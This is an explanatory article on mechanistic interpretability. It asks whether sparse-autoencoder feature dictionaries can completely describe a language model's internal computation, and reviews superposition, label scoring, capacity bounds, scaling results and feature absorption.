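# Can a finite labelled feature dictionary fully account for a neural network's computation?

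## What is a labelled feature dictionary, and what would a full account be?

A labelled feature dictionary is a list of patterns in a neural network's internal activity, each with a short description in ordinary words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, build these lists mostly for language models, the networks behind chatbots. One pattern might be labelled "legal terms", another "words beginning with w". Only a few of the patterns are present on any one input, and adding them together roughly reproduces the network's internal activity at that point. Ideally, the list lets someone reason about the network using the descriptions rather than thousands of raw numbers. Whether such a list could be complete depends on how researchers make it and what they expect a complete one to do.

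### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation. In some parts of the network, each of these numbers is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Labelling the neurons one at a time mostly doesn't work, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

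The dictionary approach starts from features instead. A feature is a property or intermediate variable that the network itself represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open, whether or not any tool has found it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, the space in which each activation is a point. If French text has a direction, then pushing an activation along it should make the model behave more as it does on French, and the activation's projection onto that direction should measure roughly how French the input is. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented this way. On the strong version, an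 activation is therefore approximately a weighted sum of feature directions and nothing else. The strong feature hypothesis adds to this the assumptions that people can understand every one of those features and that the network does all its computing with them. If it is true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a law.

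A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one direction also picks up features active along overlapping directions, but the interference is small if few features are active at once.

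*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of $+1$ means that only the first feature is on, and $-1$ means that only the second is. A value of 0 can mean that both are off or that both are on. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second therefore makes mistakes only when both are on. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder captures exactly half, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore share a number with little error, but only if the decoder is nonlinear.

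Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues point out that these can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns the directions

Nobody knows in advance which features a trained network has, so researchers estimate directions from its activations, usually with a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one place in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation by combining a few learned directions. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations.

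An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry in the dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = Wz + b$$

The columns of $W$ are the entries' directions and $b$ is a constant offset. L0 is the average number of nonzero strengths per input. The dictionary's width is its number of columns, which normally exceeds the number of dimensions in the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on their 512-neuron layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained widths of up to 16 million on GPT-4's activations. Width can overstate the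 number of entries in use, since some stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries stopped activating without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest dictionary, which used them.

Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small, the loss:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, and it penalises using many entries at once. Penalising L0 directly would be more natural, but a count of nonzero strengths doesn't change when the strengths move slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum instead creates two problems. First, an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening all its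 directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1. Second, the penalty also reduces the strengths of entries that belong in the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths on each input and setting the rest to zero. The researcher then chooses the sparsity directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error.

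A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, the first tracking how French a text is and the second how legal it is, and one activation is $(3, 3.2)$. A dictionary with one entry along each axis rebuilds it exactly, with strengths 3 and 3.2 and two active entries. A dictionary with a single entry along the diagonal is sparser, but its closest reconstruction is $(3.1, 3.1)$, at a strength of about 4.38, which leaves a squared error of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

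The strengths sum to 6.2 in the first case and 4.38 in the second, so the diagonal has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 0.011. The choice of $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between sparsity and exactness, and nothing about the language model determines that choice. The network might use "French" and "legal" as separate variables, or it might have a single variable for French legal text, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. The loss also ignores what the network does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an entry's effects on the output can then serve as a separate check on it.

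### How labels are written and scored

So far the dictionary is only a list of directions. To label an entry, a person or a language model reads passages that strongly activate it and describes what they have in common. With thousands of entries, this has to be automated. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) uses a procedure from OpenAI that also scores each label. GPT-4 reads samples of text on which the entry is active and writes a description. A language model then uses that description to predict how active the entry will be on each token of some other samples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the label didn't help.

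Their scores for the first five entries of one dictionary give a fair idea of the results, because the order is arbitrary and the entries weren't picked for scoring well. An entry for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for parts of names 0.33, and one for legal terms 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than a label with no predictive value. The highest score, 0.57, went to an entry that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, less strongly, to personal names and some nouns, so the label that predicted best doesn't name one thing. These are early results on small models, though on average the entries scored far better than single neurons or directions from older methods.

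A label that is too broad can also get a high score. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Labelling it as active on every "stop" gets a high score, because the scoring gives more weight to recall (whether the label covers the cases where the entry is active) than to precision (whether the entry is active wherever the label implies). They expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, because the entries are rarer and more specific. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder version in an entry that is active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Separate entries cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first entry's contribution from the activation mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, so "apostrophes that an s is likely to follow" would describe the entry better than the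 natural label, "apostrophes".

Some features may also have no good label. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently reuse concepts that people have no words for. A dictionary could contain the right direction for such a concept but have a blank or misleading label for it.

### Five things "fully account" could demand

A dictionary can rebuild a network's activations without explaining the network. At least five different demands separate the two, and a dictionary can meet some of them and fail the others.

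The weakest requirement is reconstruction, which means that the weighted sum should equal the activation or come close enough. The standard measure is unexplained variance, the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

A small error can still matter, because it may lie in the direction that later layers depend on. So one might also require that the network produce the same outputs when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. Researchers often report this as the share of loss recovered, where "loss" here means the language model's prediction error. If a model's loss is 3 normally, 10 with the layer's activations deleted, and 3.35 with the rebuilt activations, the dictionary has recovered 95% of the difference. This percentage can be high even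 when the substitution does substantial damage, because deleting the activations raises the loss so much. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-entry dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

Neither of these demands covers mechanism, meaning how the network computes each feature and what it then uses the feature for. If an entry for "the answer is 12" is active while a model does a sum, the dictionary shows that the answer is present, but not whether the model added 5 and 7 or had memorised the result. The encoder doesn't show this either, because it calculates the entry's strength from the finished activation, not from the steps the network's earlier layers used to produce it. Shi and colleagues separate the two kinds of claim on a six-level scale. The fourth level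 is preserving the model's behaviour under substitution, and the sixth is an account in terms of features that correctly predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. A dictionary can reach the fourth level without reaching the sixth. Transcoders, sparse dictionary models that predict a component's output from its input, are an attempt to get closer to the mechanism.

In a full account, the labels would predict both when an entry is active and what changes when someone turns it up or down, and these predictions would have to fit together, as Bricken and colleagues also require. This requirement is separate from substitution because the decoder uses only the entries' numerical strengths, so replacing every label with nonsense wouldn't change the substitution score. Gao and colleagues suggest testing both requirements together by predicting each entry's strength from its label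 alone, feeding those simulated strengths to the decoder, and measuring how much of the network's performance survives. This test counts only the part of the dictionary that a reader of the labels could have used.

Finally, a full account must cover inputs outside the sample, because a dictionary could meet all the earlier demands on the sampled text and fail elsewhere. In the toy layer, suppose that every French text in the training sample was also a legal text, and every legal text was also French, so that all the activations lay close to the diagonal. The diagonal entry would then reconstruct the sample well, with errors around 0.02. But it would rebuild a French love letter with activation $(3, 0)$ as $(1.5, 1.5)$, with a squared error of 4.5, and a reader of the label would conclude that the letter is a mildly legal document. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. According to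 the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the sample, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Bricken and colleagues therefore want labels to hold for unusual and even synthetic inputs.

These demands are stricter than the goals dictionary builders usually set. Bricken and colleagues asked that entries explain a significant portion of what a layer does, which is a reasonable aim for a research tool. Barez and colleagues list "completeness" among their standards for interpretability methods, but they measure it by unexplained variance, recovered loss and the share of inputs on which the identified components matter. A dictionary could do well on all three measures and still fail to explain the mechanism or the unusual inputs.

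### Two dictionaries that succeed too easily

If reconstruction were all that mattered, the answer would trivially be yes. For any finite sample of activations, a dictionary could have one entry pointing in the exact direction of each activation. It would rebuild the sample perfectly with one active entry at a time, and would pass the substitution test on that sample because the rebuilt activations would be identical to the originals. But this dictionary would be a lookup table. The only accurate label for an entry would be something like "the ninth token of document 4,112", and activations from a new document would fall between the entries. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with infinitely many entries, only one of them active at a time, can reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, repeats the warning.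 The standard loss doesn't rule out such a dictionary either, since the one-entry-per-datapoint solution is among the best possible ones in the wide limit that *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses.

A dictionary at the opposite extreme, a very small one, can also succeed trivially. Suppose the dictionary for the 512-neuron layer has 512 entries, one along each neuron's axis. It reconstructs every activation exactly, including those from inputs nobody has tried. But it only lists the neurons again. Many entries are still active at once, and one still responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

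So a dictionary needs both sparsity and a limit on size. The dictionaries that researchers train are sparse and much smaller than a lookup table. The widest one in *Towards Monosemanticity* had about 61,000 training activations per entry, and the GPT-4 dictionary had about 2,500 training tokens per entry, so neither could have given each datapoint its own entry. The question is whether a finite, labelled dictionary like these can meet all five demands together.

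## Why expect a large enough dictionary to be complete?

The case for completeness starts from the strong feature hypothesis. The clearest statement of it is in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an August 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Smith thought that much of the field's work relied on the hypothesis without anyone having stated it, so he stated it in order to question it.

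### Which assumption does which work

The hypothesis builds on an idea from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes an "ideal" image classifier in which each neuron responds to a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout. A real network has too few neurons for this, but the hopeful view is that it approximates the ideal one through superposition.

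Smith separates the assumptions that turn this picture into a claim about completeness. Superposition only affects the length of the list. Completeness follows from the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, because if the network works only with feature directions, a list of all the directions leaves nothing out. The weak version, that networks represent many things as directions, doesn't imply completeness. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak version, but even many examples of such directions don't show that networks use nothing else.

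The labels also depend on a further assumption, which Smith calls monosemanticity, that each direction has one meaning a person can grasp without looking at the rest of the network. His counterexample is the counter in a program's loop. A network might devote a direction to such a counter, and its calculation might depend on it. But the count corresponds to nothing in the input or the output, so a researcher who read the passages on which that direction's dictionary entry was active would find little evidence of what it meant. A dictionary full of such entries could contain every direction the network uses and still be nearly useless to a reader.

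Smith became more confident after publishing the essay, and wrote in a later review that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been the better title. His main reason is a regress, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature comes to respond to the right things. He now thinks this problem probably always ruled out any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. He finds it more defensible to claim only that directions are the network's internal format, whether or not people can understand them, but he doubts that too. He reports that the full hypothesis is much less influential among interpretability researchers than it was in 2024.

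The regress seems to be a stronger objection to a dictionary as an explanation of mechanism than as an inventory of what the network represents. A large enough dictionary might therefore still be a complete inventory, but we would need a reason to think that the inventory is finite. Smith also argues that a network may contain knowledge for which it has no feature at all, which would undermine the inventory too.

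### Why anyone wants a list

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gave the main argument for breaking activations into features in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The argument starts from the size of activation space. Suppose someone tries to understand a layer by checking what the network does in each region of that space, and divides each dimension only into "high" and "low". The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A layer with 10 dimensions has 1,024 regions. A layer with 512 has about $10^{154}$, so any sample of inputs will miss almost all of them.

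Computer memory has the same problem. A program's memory can be in an astronomical number of states, but someone reverse engineering the program can divide the memory into variables, work out what each one means, and read the code to see how they interact. The length of this description depends on the number of variables rather than the number of states. Olah proposes treating features as the variables and the network's weights as the code. He also points out that the weights are already a finite description of the network. The difficulty is therefore in finding a finite description that people can read.

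A dictionary reduces the work of explaining a layer only if researchers can understand each feature independently. If a layer has 512 features that are each on or off, and each means the same thing whatever else is on, then 512 explanations are enough. If the meaning of each feature depended on all the others, researchers would have to explain $2^{512}$ combinations.

Even a list of independent features could be too long for anyone to understand. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that feature families, which are groups of features that differ only in the value of some variable, will help. Vision models have families of features that vary by orientation, scale or hue, and some language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y". If a model had one of these for each of 50,000 tokens in each of 100 languages, the dictionary would need 5 million entries, but a reader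 would need only one rule with two variables. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand because it is organised. He calls the essay's ideas extremely speculative, including the idea that a complete set of features would let researchers check a model's whole behaviour.

### How many features can one layer hold?

If a layer could hold infinitely many features, no finite dictionary could list them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many fit. They first separate two claims that other researchers often treat as one.

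The first claim, linear representation, is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe $b_i$, another vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within some tolerance $\epsilon$:

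$$\lvert b_i \cdot x - z_i \rvert < \epsilon$$

Linear representation is about how the network writes features into a layer, and linear accessibility is about how a later layer or a researcher can read them out. An SAE's decoder relies on linear representation, and its encoder on something close to linear accessibility.

A feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature itself. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a "cat" probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction can still give a perfect reading. But with more features than dimensions, the probes can't all be perpendicular to every other feature's direction, so some interference remains. Each other active feature $j$ adds $z_j (b_i \cdot a_j)$ to the reading for feature $i$, where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its direction, and $b_i$ is the probe for feature $i$.

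Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If every overlap $b_i \cdot a_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon/k$, then the total interference stays below $\epsilon$, even if all of it pushes the same way. Random directions can achieve this. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$, which shrinks so fast that a modest increase in $d$ makes room for a huge number of additional directions. Setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ and counting all the pairs gives a sufficient number of dimensions:

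$$d = O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log m}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Garg and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed tolerance, any set of directions and probes needs on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions, so no other arrangement could do much better. Nonlinear decoding needs far fewer. An older result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if the decoder can search for the set of strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the activation.

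SAE encoders add an offset and a ReLU to each probe, so they aren't purely linear, but Garg and colleagues show that this hardly changes the bound. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if no threshold on the raw reading separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, no threshold after the ReLU will either. In the earlier example of two features sharing one number, the nonlinear decoder had an advantage only because errors on the rare inputs with both features on mattered little, whereas Garg and colleagues require decoding to work for every combination of $k$ features.

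Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that this requirement is too strict to describe ordinary network operation. In the worst case, all $k$ overlaps shift a reading the same way, so the interference grows in proportion to $k$. If the feature directions are random, some overlaps raise the reading and others lower it, so the interference typically grows only with the square root of $k$. For any one set of active features, linear readout then works with high probability in about $k \log m$ dimensions.

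The numbers below are only meant to illustrate the difference. They are for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, with the tolerance absorbed into the constants in the formulas and every constant set to 1.

| Features active at once | Features held if every combination must work ($d = k^2 \ln m$) | Features held if most inputs must work ($d = k \ln m$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about $6 \times 10^{27}$ | about $10^{222}$ |
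| 16 | 8.9 million | about $10^{111}$ |
| 32 | 55 | about $4 \times 10^{55}$ |
| 300 | 1 | about 850,000 |

The layer can always hold 4,096 features along perpendicular directions, so entries below that mean that superposition gains nothing. The answer is extremely sensitive to the number of features active at once, and nobody knows that number for a real model. It is also sensitive to the constants. Vompa gives an explicit condition, which without noise is roughly

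$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this guarantees room for about 390 billion features when 16 are active, and about 44,000 when 32 are. These are still guarantees for random directions, so a trained network might do better or worse. Vompa checked the theory on simulated dictionaries, where the predicted failure rates became accurate as failures became rare, but a trained network doesn't choose its directions at random. He notes that "Christmas" and "December" may share similar directions, which helps the readout when they occur together, and that "Christmas in July" requires reading them apart. A layer that works on most inputs is good enough for a language model. A full account also has to cover the unusual inputs, where this guarantee is weakest.

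For a given layer, tolerance and number of features active at once, only finitely many features can be read out linearly. The tolerance matters because a circle contains infinitely many directions, and if only one feature were ever active, a decoder with perfect precision could tell them all apart in just two dimensions. Real networks compute with limited precision, so they can't distinguish infinitely many features this way.

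A dictionary with $10^{111}$ entries is finite but too large to be useful. These figures describe what a layer could store, though, and a network also has to compute with what it stores. Shi and colleagues stress that, for some families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more width to be able to compute any task in the family than a layer needs just to store the outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two results of this kind. Hänni and colleagues built networks that emulate sparse logical circuits roughly $d^{3/2}$ wide, and Adler and Shavit reached a capacity close to $d^2$. For the 4,096-dimensional layer, again ignoring constants, these come to about 260,000 and 17 million features.

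Those numbers are the most encouraging for the hopeful view, because 17 million is about the width of dictionaries that researchers have already trained. But they come from networks that people designed for particular tasks, so they don't show how many features a trained language model uses. Vompa also points out that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can do the kind of step-by-step nonlinear decoding that lets a network pack features more densely. If a language model does this, it could hold features that a standard SAE encoder can't read, however wide the dictionary is.

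### What happened when researchers trained wider dictionaries

Capacity arguments show that a complete list might exist, and Shi and colleagues review conditions under which training could identify the right directions. Whether wider dictionaries get closer to such a list is an empirical question. In the best-known attempt, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on a larger one.

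It did carry over, at least in the sense that the researchers found many entries with convincing labels. One entry in the smallest dictionary responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero. When the researchers set the entry to three times its maximum strength on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a real bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. The label "code error" predicts both when the entry is active and what changing it does, and a full account would need the same from every entry's label.

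The researchers picked out examples like this one, so these examples show only that good entries exist. In random samples of 100 entries and 100 neurons, the entries were significantly more interpretable on average. The dictionary also has some of the organisation that Olah hoped for, since entries with similar directions tend to have related meanings. For example, the entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the entry for Lake Tahoe is further away.

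Over the range that Templeton and colleagues tested, training loss also fell approximately as a power law in compute when they split the compute sensibly between widening the dictionary and training it for longer. Each doubling of compute reduced the loss by about the same proportion. Gao and colleagues reported similarly clean scaling laws for width and sparsity. Results like these are a large part of why scaling seemed promising, since larger language models had improved in much the same way.

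A steady fall in the loss doesn't imply that it will ever reach zero, or that the loss measures the right thing. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy but say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary. Gao and colleagues scaled a dictionary in the same way to 16 million entries, and GPT-4 still performed like a much weaker model when it had to use the activations rebuilt from it. The Sonnet dictionaries weren't close to complete reconstruction either. Templeton and colleagues report that these dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

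Many of the additional entries also did nothing. In the widest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the narrowest, so only about 12 million of the 34 million were in use. (A test like this can't tell a dead entry from one for something that comes up once in a billion tokens, but the researchers attribute the problem to their training procedure and expected to reduce it.)

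### The long tail of rare concepts

To find out what was missing, Templeton and colleagues looked for entries that matched particular concepts. They gave Sonnet a phrase naming the concept, took the five entries most active at the end of the phrase, and had Sonnet describe what each responded to. A person then judged whether any description picked out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the widest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

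The missing concepts followed a pattern. The researchers tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had their own entry and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting an entry was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. As a rule of thumb:

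$$\text{entries needed} \approx \frac{1}{\text{frequency of the concept}}$$

The widest dictionary, with 12 million working entries, should therefore have an entry for about half the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. The researchers would expect to need around a billion working entries for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

This is probably the best evidence that wider dictionaries come closer to covering what a model has learned. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working entries, the results for all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same curve. So a researcher can predict, at least for nameable things like cities and animals, roughly what a given dictionary will lack and how much wider the next one has to be. The wider dictionaries also cover some subjects that the narrower ones missed altogether. For example, the 4-million and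 34-million dictionaries have a group of entries about earthquakes, but none of the nearby entries in the smallest dictionary seem related.

The same rule suggests that training a complete dictionary would take a very large amount of compute. If, as Templeton and colleagues assume, a concept must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn an entry for it, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of entries. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the number of entries. Going from 12 million working entries to a billion is an 83-fold increase, which would multiply the compute by nearly 7,000. The dictionary would also be very large. Each entry needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so a billion entries for a single layer with 4,096 dimensions would take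 about 8 trillion numbers.

There is no obvious place to stop before then. In many kinds of data, the thousandth most common item is about a thousandth as common as the most common one. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that it may explain their result. If concepts follow it, each tenfold increase in width adds concepts that are about ten times rarer, and even rarer ones remain. Any particular model has seen only a finite amount of text, so its supply of rarer concepts must end somewhere, but modern models have seen so much text that this limit is of little practical help.

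The outlook is somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests, partly because a concept without its own entry may still be present in the reconstruction if several entries identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The 60% figure for London boroughs therefore doesn't measure how much information the dictionary lost. But relying on combinations changes what a complete list means, because the reader also has to know how entries combine.

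Completing the dictionary could also take less compute if the frequency pattern mainly reflects the SAE's training data. The SAEs were trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training text, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations. Sonnet may represent rare concepts less distinctly, or the SAE may have seen too few examples to learn them. If the second explanation is right, researchers could fill gaps with much less compute by training on text that mentions the rare concepts often. They would have to know which concepts to look for, though, and one of the main attractions of dictionary learning is not having to decide in advance what the dictionary should contain. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute needed for each entry. Templeton and colleagues suggest training groups of entries that specialise in different inputs, or using information about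 which parts of an activation affect the model's output to learn rare features from less data.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) estimated that its dictionaries were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in the one layer it studied. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet had, and they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. They had no estimate of the total number of features and no way to tell when they had found them all, and they weren't certain that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

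## Do dictionaries of different sizes find the same features?

Talk of "all the features" in a layer assumes that the layer has a definite set of them. If it does, and if SAEs find that set, then SAEs of different widths should produce compatible dictionaries, and so should two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), many researchers hoped the set would be unique and complete, with features that could not be divided further. The paper calls such features canonical units. Since 2023, several groups have compared dictionaries and found that they disagree a lot, but it's less clear what this means for completeness.

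### How one entry becomes several

*Towards Monosemanticity* gave early evidence that dictionaries of different sizes find different features. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of several widths for the same layer of a one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 entries has one entry for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. That entry seems to be active on every token of these strings. The dictionary with 4,096 entries has three base64 entries, and the one with 16,384 has many more. In this pattern, called feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones.

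The three base64 entries correspond to real differences in the text. One responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The digit entry gives much less support to another digit coming next, which makes sense because the model's tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token. The third entry seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that its strings decode to readable text. They hadn't expected the model to distinguish between kinds of base64 and probably wouldn't have looked for it.

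Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a narrower dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, less specific entries. On this view, a narrow dictionary is a summary of a wide one, and choosing the right width isn't very important. But they also saw that entries could both split and merge as the dictionary widened. A wide dictionary that merges two of a narrow dictionary's entries isn't simply a more detailed version of it.

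### When a broad entry has holes in it

Some splitting is harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A reader who knows about both entries loses no information. In the same experiments, the researchers also found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption.

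The researchers chose a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word, and studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents that letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on labelled examples and looked for the dictionary entry that best matched it. In one dictionary with about 16,000 entries, entry 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, is 0.81. But entry 6510 does not activate on the word "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Entry 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

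Entry 1085 carries the information about the letter instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one). That is about a fifth of entry 6510's similarity, but entry 1085 is about five times as strong on "short" as entry 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting entry 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other entry. After the researchers removed the "S" component from its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

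Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy layer with four features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as "short" occurs only when "starts with S" is true. The entry for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions.

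This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one diagonal entry than for two separate ones, as in the French and legal example. Here the diagonal entry also rebuilds the activation exactly, so training favours the version with the hole.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it counts only cases where the main entries are completely inactive and a single other entry dominates. The increase with width is a problem for the plan to widen dictionaries until they are complete. The natural label for entry 6510 is "starts with S", but an accurate label would need a list of exceptions, which a reader has no way of guessing.

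### Moving entries from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

Splitting and absorption rearrange information that a narrower dictionary may already hold in some form. Leask and colleagues tested whether wider dictionaries also add information that narrower ones lack. In a method they call stitching, they inserted an entry from a wide SAE into a narrow one and checked whether the reconstruction got better or worse.

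The two-number layer from earlier, with one number for French and one for legal text, shows why this works. Suppose a narrow dictionary has only a "French" entry, so it rebuilds the activation $(3, 3.2)$ as $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 10.24. Inserting a "legal" entry from a wider dictionary fixes the second number and reduces the error to 0. If we instead insert a "French prose" entry, which points in the same direction as "French" and has a strength of 3 on this text, the reconstruction becomes $(6, 0)$. The error rises to 19.24 because the reconstruction now includes French twice.

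Leask and colleagues call entries like "legal" novel. Entries like "French prose" are finer versions of ones the narrow dictionary already has, so they have to replace the old ones.

They applied this to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Trying every combination of entries would have taken too long, so they sorted entries by direction. For GPT-2, an entry counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every entry in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. When they inserted entries one at a time into the narrowest dictionary, those below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it, which broadly supported the rule. They set the threshold at 0.4 for Gemma, so the line between novel and finer entries is partly a matter of judgement.

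Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 entries of the smallest. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error is 3.29 on text where this entry is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rises less on the same text, from 2.23 to 2.52. The "make sure" entry therefore captures part of what the smallest dictionary misses, and the other entries without counterparts showed a similar pattern on average.

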